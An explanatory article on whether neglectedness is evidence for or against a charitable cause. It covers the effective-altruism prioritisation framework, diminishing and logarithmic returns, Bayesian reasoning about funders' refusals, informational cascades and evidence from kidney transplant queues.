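# Neglectedness as evidence that a cause is unpromising

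## What is a neglected problem, and why is neglect usually counted in its favour?

Cause prioritisation compares problems, such as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war, by how much good a further donation or year of work would do in each. It is mainly a practice of effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who look for the most beneficial uses of money and time. They usually count neglect in a problem's favour because they expect a newcomer to achieve more where few people have worked. Others count neglect against a problem, because informed people who had the chance to work on it and chose not to may have seen that it mattered little or that nobody could solve it. This second inference is hard to judge without knowing how the first one works.

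### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

What a donor wants to know is marginal impact, the good done by the next unit of resources, whether that unit is a dollar or a year of labour. For most problems nobody can measure it directly. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, devised a way of breaking it into parts that are easier to estimate, and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, later put numbers to the parts. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* they are:

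- importance (or scale): how much good it would do to solve the whole problem;
- tractability (or solvability): how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources, such as a doubling, would solve;
- neglectedness: how few resources already go to the problem.

Written as ratios, the three multiply to give marginal impact:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

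The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The third ratio, the proportional increase in spending from an extra dollar, is one divided by current spending, so it is larger when the budget is small.

Suppose that solving a disease would give people a million years of healthy life, that each 1 percent increase in resources solves 0.1 percent of the problem, and that $10 million a year goes to it now. Another $100,000 is a 1 percent increase, so it solves 0.1 percent of the problem and yields 1,000 healthy years at $100 each. If the budget were $1 billion instead, the same $100,000 would be a 0.01 percent increase and would yield 10 healthy years at $10,000 each.

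Problems differ so much on each criterion that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. For crowdedness, the amount of money and labour already going to a problem, a problem gets 0 points at $100 billion a year and 12 points at $100,000 or less. That is a millionfold range, against a ten-thousandfold range for tractability, so neglect alone can move a problem far up the ranking. Michael Wiebe, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* that, oddly, a problem with no points for importance, none for tractability and 12 for crowdedness would rank above a problem with 4, 4 and 2. 80,000 Hours does not take its totals literally, since they imply that some problems are 10,000 times as good to work on as others, which its staff do not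 believe.

Even the size of the budget is partly a matter of judgement. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy estimated spending against lead poisoning in poorer countries. Its staff counted money spent through channels a philanthropist might also use, left out private investment and basic research on how lead does its harm, and arrived at $10–15 million a year. The choice of what to count matters more for ageing. Very few institutes study the causes of ageing itself, but 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress against it probably comes from general biomedical research, on which the world spends far more. It scores only the direct effort and accounts for the other research under tractability, because doubling direct effort will solve less if other researchers have already tried many of the promising approaches in their own work.

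### Two meanings of "neglected"

In the framework, a neglected problem is one that has few resources, whether or not it should have more. In everyday English, a neglected child or garden is one that has had less care than it should have had.

Wiebe saw that the everyday meaning of "neglected" makes the criterion circular. The criterion is supposed to help people find problems where an extra dollar does unusual good. But to know that a problem has received less than it deserves, they must already know how much good extra money would do there. Advice to work on whatever the world has improperly ignored is therefore correct, but it doesn't help anyone find those problems. Wiebe proposed that people speak of "crowdedness" instead, which doesn't imply a judgment about how much a problem deserves.

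Even careful writing sometimes mixes the two meanings, although a cause can get very little attention and still get all that it merits. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* introduces neglectedness as a question of whether a cause gets "adequate" attention and resources, and in the next sentence states a preference for causes that get less attention from others.

Spending relative to the size of a problem seems to measure neglect in the everyday sense. According to Coefficient Giving, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and attracts roughly 100 times as much research money. Oehlsen puts philanthropic spending on lead exposure at 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost, about a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis and at most a thousandth of that for cancer. She takes such a ratio as a hint that others may have overlooked some easy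 gains, but adds that nothing about tractability can be inferred from it. This is a serious omission, because a vast problem that nobody can solve can have the same ratio as one that a single cheap regulation would end.

Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications evaluating neglectedness*, points out that people go by the resources already invested because these are easier to measure, but that it is difficult to infer the value of further resources from them. From here on, a neglected problem therefore means one that receives little money and labour, whether or not it should receive more.

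### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns link a small budget to a large marginal impact. People take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before. Oehlsen gives the example of a grantmaker who wants to save children's lives and can pay either for malaria prevention in sub-Saharan Africa or for childhood cancer treatment in the United States. A year's preventive malaria drugs cost between $5 and $6.50 per child in several African countries, so the grantmaker starts with malaria prevention, in the places where the drugs save the most lives for the money. Once those children have the drugs, the next dollar goes to other districts, such as those where malaria is rarer or delivery costs more, and it saves fewer lives. If the money lasted long enough, a dollar for malaria would save no more children than a dollar for cancer, and the grantmaker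 would begin to fund both.

In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a rule for how steeply returns fall. He suggested that in a field with many separate problems, the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, and he called this the law of logarithmic returns.

Suppose a field has thirty open questions, all equally valuable. Ten cost $100,000 each to answer, ten cost $1 million each and ten cost $10 million each. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first $1 million answers ten questions, the next $10 million answers ten more, and the last ten take $100 million. Each batch does as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much. As long as the questions' difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude like this, and harder questions are not generally more valuable, each tenfold increase in resources does about as much good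 as the previous one. The same is true of each doubling.

In symbols, let R be the resources spent on a problem and B the total benefit. Then

B = k ln R + c

where c is a constant and k reflects how important and how tractable the problem is. The benefit of one more dollar is the slope of this curve:

dB/dR = k/R

Marginal impact is therefore proportional to 1/R. An extra dollar does 100 times as much good on a problem that receives $1 million a year as on an otherwise equal problem that receives $100 million. Strictly, R is everything spent so far, but yearly budgets give the same ratio if both fields have grown exponentially at the same rate. In the three-part framework, logarithmic returns mean that doubling the resources solves the same share of the problem at any budget, so tractability stays constant and crowding changes only the third ratio.

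The evidence for the law of logarithmic returns is decent but imprecise. If spending grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a constant rate. The United States has approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that running out of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. He also tested the law in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, and researchers who worked on all the unsolved ones at once because they could not tell which were easy. The marginal return after 1,000 units of spending was about a quarter of the return after 200, where the law predicts a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of 1.4, where the law predicts 2. He suspected that the model exaggerated this slower decline, since in most real fields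 new questions open up as work goes on.

The law is also least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, and many neglected problems are at the beginning. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Cotton-Barratt says that first-rate contributors are an uncertain measure of progress. But if progress follows a square-root curve, marginal impact is proportional to 1/√R, so a hundredfold gap in spending makes only a tenfold gap in marginal impact, compared with a hundredfold gap under the logarithmic law.

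The formula also gives absurd answers when R is near zero, because k/R grows without limit and the first dollar into an empty field becomes almost infinitely valuable. To avoid this, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million is already going to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract somebody. Some projects also achieve almost nothing until they have paid their set-up costs, so their returns rise before they fall. The factor of 100 is a reasonable first guess for two established fields, but it is much less reliable for a field with three people in it.

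### What "otherwise equal" takes for granted

The hundredfold advantage applies only when problems are "otherwise equal", which real problems seldom are. 80,000 Hours observes that governments and large foundations already vigorously pursue mass immunisation of children, and concludes that it is less likely to be a top opportunity for future donors. Wiebe objects that this does not strictly follow. Diminishing returns imply that immunisation offers less per dollar now than it would with a smaller budget, but not that it offers less than another problem with a different returns curve. If immunisation had 100 times the other problem's budget and 200 times its k, the next dollar would still do twice as much good in immunisation.

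Donors can usually estimate R fairly well but k rather badly, because their estimates of importance and tractability always miss some part of k. To infer a large marginal impact from a small budget, they must assume that this missing part is about as large, on average, in neglected problems as in crowded ones. That would be true if the world had allocated resources to problems without regard to their promise. People who use the framework often leave this assumption unstated, although the inference that neglect is a good sign depends on it.

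The assumption has some basis. Coefficient Giving describes philanthropists who choose a cause because it is familiar, because a relative fell ill or because a news story moved them, and Oehlsen notes that many foundations follow commitments their founders had already made. Funding given for such reasons is little evidence about k. But the argument from neglect is that, to the extent that funders recognised promising causes and funded them, a small budget is evidence of a small k.

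80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only where other people have bad reasons for neglecting a problem. It mentions that research on ageing is neglected partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. It still counts neglect in a problem's favour, other things being equal, because it considers society's mechanisms for doing good "far from efficient".

In finance, an efficient market is one whose prices already reflect the available information, so that outsiders cannot reliably beat it. If a share were plainly too cheap, traders would buy it for the profit, and their buying would push the price up until it was no longer cheap. Donors, governments and researchers also look for good value, but often there is no profit in finding it. Public goods are the standard case. A public good is a benefit that people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and that one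 person's enjoyment does not use up. Examples range from street lighting in a town to a lower risk of pandemics worldwide. A company has little reason to provide such a benefit, however much it is worth to everyone together, because it cannot exclude people who do not pay.

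## How can neglect count against a cause?

Companies may ignore a problem because nobody would pay them to solve it, but foundation staff, civil servants, academics and volunteers also look for problems to work on, and they have rewards other than profit. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, names some of these in GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013): recognition, pride in doing a job well, and altruism. Some people also look for whatever others have missed, as foundation staff often told GiveWell. Karnofsky argued that where many people have such motives, the best opportunities will tend to get backing, even if nobody surveys the whole of philanthropy to see where money is short.

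He called the strength of this tendency broad market efficiency, which he treated as a spectrum. At the inefficient end, a newcomer with modest talent and dedication can regularly find outstanding opportunities that others have missed, while at the efficient end only the most talented and dedicated can. If efficiency were zero, a donor could learn nothing about a cause from the absence of other funders. The higher it is, the more reason a donor has to ask why other funders stayed away.

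### The premises

Suppose a donor reads about a parasitic disease and works out that a cheap drug would give people a year of healthy life for every $20 spent. The donor then discovers that no government or foundation is paying for it. The argument from neglect runs as follows:

1. Other people looked at the problem.
2. They could judge how promising it was.
3. They wanted what the donor wants.
4. They could have acted.
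5. They did not act.

Therefore the problem is probably less promising than it looks to the donor.

The donor can check premise 5 fairly directly, by searching for budgets. The other premises are about what other people knew and wanted, and each can be false or only partly true. If doctors first described the disease last year, perhaps nobody has looked, and the lack of funding is hardly evidence of anything. Premise 2 can hold even if the other people are no wiser than the donor, because they only need one fact that the donor lacks, for example that the drug causes such bad nausea that most patients stop taking it. Premise 4 fails for a foundation whose charter confines it to its home city, even if its staff want to help.

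Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. A drug company may have judged the disease correctly and still passed it over because the patients are too poor to pay. Charities also differ in their aims. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only 4 charities that focus on factory farming in a list of 76 British animal charities. The essay attributes this to people's imperfect rationality, but many of the other 72 may have had another aim. Someone who opens a shelter for stray dogs has not necessarily judged that helping chickens is a poor use of money.

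Neglect may be weaker evidence against a cause when a donor has unusual values. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Brian Tomasik, who writes on altruism and animal suffering, gave the example of a donor who cares about insects nearly as much as about large animals. Few people do, so for this donor, others' lack of interest is weak evidence about how much good the money could do. Karnofsky agreed that philanthropy looks less efficient to someone with unusual values. But he argued that if a donor sees wonderful opportunities that everyone else ignores, and can explain this only by having very different values, that is some reason to doubt the values, because introspection is not a perfectly reliable guide to them. Tomasik accepted this, and added that the doubt should be smaller if people's values are detailed and largely random, since other people are then not pursuing the same goals.

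When the premises hold, neglect has two opposite effects on a donor's estimate of marginal impact, k/R, where k stands for importance and tractability. A small R raises the estimate, but neglect also gives the donor a reason to lower k, which reduces it.

### When others have examined a cause and rejected it

In the rejection version of the argument, informed people studied the cause and decided against it. A health ministry might have tried the parasite drug ten years ago, seen patients stop taking it, and dropped the plan without publishing anything. The donor would then know about the encouraging laboratory results but not the failed trial.

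Tomasik recommends this kind of suspicion in an essay on why charities seldom differ astronomically in cost-effectiveness. If nobody has proposed an idea before, there may be a good reason that its inventor has missed, and an analysis that makes a cause look far better than all others is probably flawed. The flaw need not ruin the idea, but it may be large enough to remove the astronomical advantage. He also observes that easy ideas are much more common than hard ones, so a person who believes they have a new idea has probably had an easy one. This supports premise 1, since other people are likely to have had an easy idea too.

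There is also a statistical reason to doubt a neglected cause. Suppose that ten funders assess a useless project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and whoever makes the mistake funds the project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe a closely related problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine several altruists, each of whom could launch an initiative that would significantly affect the others. They propose a principle that would discourage people from acting alone, because the initiative goes ahead more often than it should if each altruist relies only on personal judgement.

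A donor who pays for an unpopular drug usually risks little more than the money, so the case for holding back is weaker than in their examples. The donor may still be the one funder in ten who got it wrong. That possibility deserves more weight the more separate assessments other people made. If nine funders turned the drug down after reading the same discouraging report, their refusals tell the donor little beyond what was in the report.

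### When funders keep moving money to where it does most

Neglect can be a bad sign even if nobody has ever rejected the cause. In the equilibrium version of the argument, funders keep shifting money towards whatever does the most good with the next dollar. Returns diminish as money arrives, so the best causes gradually lose their advantage. *variation in cost effectiveness*, an entry in an online guide to effective altruism concepts, concludes that if donors gave according to cost-effectiveness, charities would become more and more equal in what an extra donation achieves. For example, according to *Market efficiency of philanthropy*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, donors struggle to find vaccine distribution that still needs their money, because the evidence for it is so strong that large institutions generally pay for it.

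An invented example with three causes shows what we could then infer from budgets. Let R be a cause's yearly budget in millions of dollars, and suppose the next $1,000 yields k ÷ (R + 10) years of healthy life. The added 10 keeps the value of the first dollar finite. k is 1,000 for malaria, 500 for clean water and 50 for the parasite.

Funders have $130 million a year and begin by splitting it evenly between malaria and clean water. At $65 million each, the next $1,000 yields 13.3 healthy years in malaria and 6.7 in clean water, so they move money to malaria until it has $90 million and clean water has $40 million. The next $1,000 then yields 10 healthy years in either. The parasite gets nothing because the first $1,000 spent on it would yield only 5 healthy years, and taking that money from malaria or clean water would lose 10.

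| Cause | k | Yearly budget | Healthy years from the next $1,000 | The same, if every k were 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1,000 | $90 million | 10 | 10 |
| Clean water | 500 | $40 million | 10 | 20 |
| Parasite | 50 | $0 | 5 | 100 |

The last column shows the estimates of a donor who knows the budgets but assumes that the three causes are equally important and tractable. This donor expects the next dollar to do twice as much good for clean water as for malaria, and ten times as much for the parasite. In fact it would do the same good for clean water as for malaria, and half as much for the parasite. Between the two funded causes, the smaller budget is a sign of a smaller k, but it doesn't indicate where the next dollar would do more good. For the parasite, the lack of any budget shows that the first dollar would do no more good than a dollar given elsewhere.

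The original donor, who expected a healthy year for every $20, was implicitly assuming that the parasite's k was 500. If the funders had agreed, they would have moved $20 million to it from malaria and $10 million from clean water, after which all three causes would have yielded 12.5 healthy years per $1,000. They moved nothing, perhaps because they know something about the drug that the donor doesn't. But they may also never have heard of the disease, or may care less about the people who catch it. The equilibrium version needs the same premises as the rejection version, and it doesn't work when they are false.

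It does not need every funder to be careful, though. Suppose sentimental donors give malaria and clean water $40 million each per year, whatever the results, and a single strategic foundation controls the other $50 million. The foundation gives all of it to malaria, so the budgets are $90 million and $40 million, as before. Karnofsky similarly observed that in real philanthropy, one or two idiosyncratic major funders can be enough to make an underfunded cause adequately funded or even overfunded. The foundation in the example needs enough money to close the gap in returns. With only $10 million, it would leave malaria at $50 million, where the next $1,000 would still yield 16.7 healthy years, compared with 10 in clean water.

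Tomasik applies the same reasoning to people. Some academics have hundreds of times as much influence on their field as others, but an outstanding academic should have no trouble winning grants, so an extra dollar for that person is worth much less than their talent alone would suggest. He compares the search for good charities to a hedge fund's search for a company that is briefly undervalued, where the fund expects others to notice soon. He says the comparison is only partial, because charity is much less efficient than finance and donors do not share one measure of good, whereas investors all measure returns in money. People who give to an art gallery out of attachment will not switch to research on world peace just because it offers more good per dollar by someone else's standard.

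The two versions lead to different conclusions about a cause with a small budget. If a hundred informed funders looked at the parasite and two gave a little, the 98 refusals are a bad sign. But if funders gave the cause $2 million and stopped because further money would do as much good elsewhere, the next dollar does as much good there as in a cause with $90 million.

### Opportunities that look too good

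A donor's view of broad market efficiency also affects which claims the donor should find plausible. If efficiency were minimal, projects with strong staff, a strong track record and great potential would be waiting for money, and a donor could set aside any cause where such projects did not quickly turn up. If it were extreme, donors would do best in areas where their own interests and experience gave them an advantage. Karnofsky placed the world between these extremes. He had started with a very low estimate of efficiency, but GiveWell's search for unfunded opportunities led him to raise it substantially. He still expected choosing causes deliberately to bring good results, but he was suspicious of any project that looked "too good to be true", because he might be missing something important.

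This suspicion is most reasonable when a project's merits are easy to see. If the parasite drug is cheap, well tested and simple to deliver, almost any competent funder could have noticed it, so the absence of funders suggests a hidden fault. Their absence is less surprising if it takes years of specialist work to recognise the drug's value.

### What the conclusion leaves open

Karnofsky's phrase "broad market efficiency" caused a misunderstanding that Tomasik had predicted in the comments. When Luke Muehlhauser, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, talked about how badly donors distribute their money, people in effective altruism would ask whether Karnofsky hadn't shown that charity is an efficient market. Muehlhauser answered that Karnofsky had never said so and did not believe it. The phrase names a scale, as "temperature" does, and using it does not imply that charity is efficient.

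Muehlhauser pointed out that donors can consistently beat the average charity by a wide margin by giving to the organisations that GiveWell recommends. He added that a market can be efficient in some respects and domains and inefficient in others. So even good evidence that funders find the best opportunities in global health would not show that they find them in animal welfare.

Karnofsky himself denied in the post that others have already taken every good opportunity. He thought that much giving involves very little thought and goes to causes far worse than the best ones. Even if funders had already covered the best $10 million of work in a promising cause, he wrote, the next $10 million could still have enormous value compared with giving to causes chosen with little thought.

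The argument also doesn't imply that a neglected cause is worthless. In the example, the parasite drug provides a year of healthy life for $200, and it gets no money only because spending on malaria or clean water provides one for $100. If the funders' total budget grew from $130 million to $280 million, they would raise malaria to $190 million and clean water to $90 million. The next $1,000 spent on either would then yield 5 healthy years, the same as if it were spent on the parasite drug.

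A donor can accept the argument and still fund the parasite drug today. Learning that nobody else pays for the drug might lower the donor's estimate from 50 healthy years per $1,000 to 20, which is still twice the estimate for malaria or clean water.

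## How far should neglect lower one's estimate of a cause?

How much the donor should lower the estimate for the parasite drug depends on how closely other funders' budgets follow facts the donor cannot see. A simple model makes this relationship exact, and invented numbers illustrate how large the reduction might be.

### When budgets follow hidden merit

Split k, a cause's importance and tractability, into P + u, where P is the promise that the donor perceives and u is the part that the donor cannot see, which may be positive or negative. If other people spend R on the cause and returns are logarithmic, the total benefit is

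B = (P + u) ln R

and the next dollar does (P + u)/R of good. Let N = 1/R, so that N is large when the cause is neglected. The donor knows P and N but can only guess at u. The best guess is the average of u among all causes with the same P and N, which statisticians write as E[u | P, N]. So

expected marginal impact = N × (P + E[u | P, N])

The slope of this expression shows how fast expected marginal impact rises with neglectedness:

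slope = P + E[u | P, N] + N × (change in E[u | P, N] per unit of N)

If other funders picked causes at random, or by values unrelated to the donor's, R would carry no information about u. If the donor's estimates were also right on average, the last two terms would be zero and the slope would be P, so neglectedness would get its full weight.

Real funders probably notice some of a cause's hidden strengths, u, and give more to causes that have them. So u tends to be lower where N is higher, and the last term is negative. The middle term is positive for crowded causes and negative for neglected ones, and it averages zero over all causes with the same P. The average slope is therefore below P. Neglectedness may still be a good sign, but a weaker one than diminishing returns alone would imply.

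How much weaker depends on the covariance of u and N, which measures how far the two move together. If u falls along a straight line as N rises, then among causes with the same P

average slope = P + N̄ × Cov(u, N) / Var(N)

where N̄ is the average of N and Var(N) measures how widely N varies. The covariance is zero when funders choose blindly, and it becomes more negative the more they know and act on.

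Suppose a group of causes all look equally good to the donor, with P = 10. Half have budgets of $1 million and half have $10 million. If budgets are unrelated to u, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the small causes. If u instead averages −4 in the small causes and +4 in the large ones, the comparison becomes 6/1 against 14/10, and the advantage drops to a factor of about 4.3. If u averages about −8.2 and +8.2, the small causes have no advantage, because their true k is only a tenth of the large causes' k. This is the equilibrium in the malaria and clean-water example, where N does not help predict marginal impact among funded causes.

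A defender of the usual practice could say that donors should use neglectedness only to choose between causes of similar importance and tractability, but a donor can match causes only on P. If two diseases look equally promising and one gets ten times as much money, the difference may come from fashion or history, or from something the other funders know. The defence works when the donor is at least as well informed as those funders, because the donor then learns nothing about u from their budgets. It also works for any neglect that the donor can trace to something other than merit, such as indifference to the patients.

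In the three-part framework, the correction for neglect applies to the scores for importance and tractability, because the neglectedness ratio depends only on current spending. A donor who takes the argument from neglect seriously should therefore score neglected causes somewhat lower on tractability or importance than their visible merits suggest.

### Five funders who did not pay

The covariance model shows which way to adjust, but it doesn't estimate how much funders know. The probabilities in this example are invented. The parasite drug is either promising or unpromising, and before checking who pays for it, the donor thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being promising. Five funders might have examined it. A funder who examines a cause backs it with probability 0.3 if it is promising and 0.02 if it is unpromising. The figure of 0.3 is low because funders with limited budgets turn down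 many good causes.

The strength of a refusal as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a refusal if the cause is promising divided by the probability of a refusal if it is not. If a funder refuses a promising cause with probability 0.7 and an unpromising one with probability 0.98, the ratio is 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A cause with a 10 percent chance of being promising has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. After one refusal, the odds fall to 0.079, which is a chance of about 7.4 percent.

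One grant would have changed the donor's estimate much more, because bad causes rarely receive grants. Its likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.02, or 15, which would raise the chance that the cause is good from 10 percent to 62.5 percent. Refusals are weak evidence here because they are common even for good causes.

If all five funders examined the drug independently and none funded it, the donor multiplies the five ratios together to get about 0.19, and the chance that the drug is promising falls to 2.0 percent. If each funder had only a 5 percent chance of having examined the drug, the probability that a given funder would not have funded it is 0.985 for a promising drug and 0.999 for an unpromising one. The five ratios then multiply to 0.93, and the chance falls only to 9.4 percent. If one funder examined the drug and the other four copied its decision, the donor counts only one refusal, and the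 chance is 7.4 percent.

The donor can weigh these figures against diminishing returns by comparing the drug with a crowded cause that all five funders back and that receives a hundred times as much money. After five independent grants, the crowded cause is almost certainly promising. The comparison assumes that all promising causes have the same k and that unpromising ones achieve nothing. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar for the drug would do 100 times as much good as a dollar for the crowded cause if both were promising, so the donor multiplies 100 by the chance that the drug is promising.

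| What the donor believes about the five funders | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the drug is promising | Expected advantage over the crowded cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examined it independently | 0.19 | 2.0% | 2-fold |
| Each had a 50% chance of having examined it | 0.47 | 4.9% | 5-fold |
| One examined it and four copied | 0.71 | 7.4% | 7-fold |
| Each had a 5% chance of having examined it | 0.93 | 9.4% | 9-fold |
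| None examined it | 1 | 10% | 10-fold |

In every row, most of the fall from the hundredfold advantage comes from the donor's initial doubt about the drug rather than from neglect. The donor began by giving the drug a 10 percent chance and is nearly certain about the crowded cause, so the advantage would be only 10-fold even if nobody had ever looked at the drug. The refusals account for the further fall from 10 to 2 in the top row, but for almost none of the fall in the row where each funder had a 5 percent chance of having looked.

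With these numbers, the crowded cause becomes the better bet only at the eighth independent refusal, when the chance that the drug is promising is about 0.7 percent. But it is harsh to assume that unpromising causes achieve nothing. If they have a tenth of the k of promising ones, the neglected cause's advantage is about 19-fold when nobody has looked and still about 12-fold after five independent refusals.

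The result also depends on how often funders back promising causes. If they backed 90 percent of the promising causes they examined, a single refusal would cut the chance that a cause is promising from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent, a larger drop than five refusals produced in the earlier example. If they had so little money that they could back only 5 percent, five careful refusals would lower the chance only to 8.7 percent, because these funders would turn down nearly every promising cause too.

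Employers seem to make this kind of allowance when they read job applications. A long spell of unemployment may mean that other employers have already turned a worker down. To isolate its effect on employers, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2012), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent fictitious résumés to real job postings in 100 American cities. Applicants who had been out of work for longer got fewer interview calls, and most of the decline came within the first eight months. The penalty was larger where the local labour market was tight. In weak markets, where good workers also struggle to find jobs, employers apparently treated a long search as less informative.

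### When funders copy one another

Treating refusals as independent is often the weakest part of the calculation, because funders talk, read the same reports and notice each other's grants. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that a long series of identical decisions can contain very little information, even when everyone making them is rational.

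In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or worthless. Each person receives a private hint that is correct with probability p, which is more than one half. Each can see what earlier people decided, but not their hints. The cost of adopting is set so that people adopt if they think the thing is more likely good than worthless, refuse if they think the opposite, and toss a coin if they think the two are equally likely.

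The same reasoning applies to a line of funders deciding in turn whether to back a new drug, each with a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. The first funder's hint is discouraging, so it refuses. The second can infer that hint from the refusal. If its own hint is also discouraging, it refuses too, but if its hint is encouraging, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose it refuses. The third funder then knows that the first hint was discouraging and that the second probably was too. Together these outweigh even an encouraging hint, so the third funder refuses whatever its own hint is. Later funders know that this refusal revealed nothing new, so they are in the same position as the third and also refuse.

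This is an informational cascade, in which people find it best to follow those ahead of them regardless of what they know themselves. If the drug is worthless, the first two funders both refuse with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595. If it is good, they both refuse with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195. The likelihood ratio of good to worthless is therefore 0.33, and it stays there however many more funders refuse. If five funders had each followed only their own hint, five refusals would have had a ratio of 0.014.

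A cascade can also settle on the wrong answer. In a later survey of the field, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give the probability that a cascade is correct as

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

Suppose a thousand funders decide in turn, each with a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, and each sees the earlier funders' choices but not their hints. The chance that they settle on the right answer is about 75 percent, only slightly better than the 70 percent for one funder deciding alone. If they could all see one another's hints, they would almost certainly reach the right answer.

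Things get worse if hints cost money, as they do when examining a drug properly takes staff time. The 2021 survey describes a version of the basic model in which people must pay for their hints. The first person pays if the price is low enough. The next person gains nothing by paying, because copying the first would be at least as good a choice whatever the new hint was. Everyone after the first therefore copies a single judgement, which leaves the chance at 7.4 percent in the five-funder example.

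A similar thing happens when one funder is known to be slightly better informed than the rest and decides early. The others then have reason to defer to that funder, and their private information is never revealed. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from following their elders. Philanthropy has no such rule, so if a large foundation with many analysts publicly turns a cause down, later refusals by twenty small foundations may add no evidence against it.

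In the example, a donor who forgets about copying would be far too pessimistic, putting the chance at 2.0 percent when 7.4 percent was right. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating opinions as independent when they come from a common source. The 2021 survey describes a model in which people who seriously underestimate how much others copy become more and more certain as a majority grows, even when the majority is wrong. In the model, people who greatly overestimate copying never settle on an answer, because a few independent decisions are enough to change their minds.

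### Evidence from kidney offers

The theory assumes that people treat other people's refusals as bad news, and American kidney patients seem to do so. The transplant system offers a dead donor's kidney to one compatible patient after another until somebody accepts. Each patient knows that everyone higher in the queue has turned it down, but does not know why. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, examined 9,384 such decisions in part of Texas, covering 275 kidneys that patients eventually accepted. Patients took only 2.9 percent of offers, and on average a kidney reached the 34th patient before anyone accepted it.

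Zhang compared 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from the same donor and with the same clinical measures. On average, the kidney accepted sooner went to the 30th patient in the queue and the other went to the 45th. Some gap would have appeared by chance, because Zhang sorted each pair by which kidney patients accepted sooner. Stronger evidence comes from a statistical model that allows for tissue match, deterioration in storage and the value of waiting for another kidney. In that model, patients still valued a kidney less the further down the queue it had gone, and Zhang ruled out the rival explanation that all of them knew something bad about the kidney that the data did not record.

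Zhang's simulations suggest that patients would have made much better use of the kidneys if they had known why earlier patients refused them. A patient might have thought well of a kidney and declined it only because a better one was likely to come soon. Patients further down the list who see only the refusal will think less of the kidney, when knowing the reason might have made them think more of it. The same could happen when a foundation admires the parasite drug but turns it down because it has already spent its budget.

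These queues were not complete cascades, since someone eventually accepted each of the 275 kidneys. Patients differ in their health and in how well a given kidney suits them, so a kidney that is wrong for thirty people may be right for the next. Funders differ too, so a donor learns less from their refusals, but they are also less likely to all follow one another blindly.

### How easily a consensus can break

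A cascade doesn't become more reliable as it grows longer, so a small amount of public information can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that, in the model, a public hint slightly weaker than one person's private hint can be enough to make people use their own information again, even if millions have been imitating one another. A possible example they give is hybrid corn in Iowa. Farmers knew about the new seed for an average of nine years before they planted it, and then adopted it widely, probably because they had learned more about how well it worked.

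Occasional news also makes the eventual consensus more accurate. If hints are right 75 percent of the time and there is no public information, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade is 81 percent. It rises to 86 percent with an average of one public hint per thousand people, and to 98 percent with ten. Long neglect is therefore more worrying in a field where funders have stayed away even as new results kept appearing. If the last published trial of the parasite drug is thirty years old, many of the later refusals may rest on that one trial, and their number shouldn't put off a donor with a new result.

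### Refusals that nobody sees

Each patient in the kidney queue knows exactly how many people have refused the kidney, but a charitable donor looking at a neglected cause usually sees only that it lacks funding, not how many others considered it and declined. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the same problem with electric cars. It is easy to find out how many Teslas people have bought, but nobody counts those who considered one and decided against it.

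When refusals are invisible, the inference depends on whether people know roughly how many others have already considered the option. The 2021 survey describes a model in which they have no idea. No cascade of refusals can start in that model, because someone who sees no adopters might well be the first to consider it. People who have some idea, for instance because they know how long the option has been available, can infer from a small number of adopters that others have probably considered it and refused.

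So neglect counts more against an older cause. Suppose that each of the five funders has a 5 percent chance per year of examining the parasite drug for the first time. After one year without a grant, the chance that the drug is promising is 9.4 percent, as in the table. After twenty years, each funder has about a 64 percent chance of having examined it, and if the drug is still without a grant, the chance that it is promising has fallen to about 3.9 percent.

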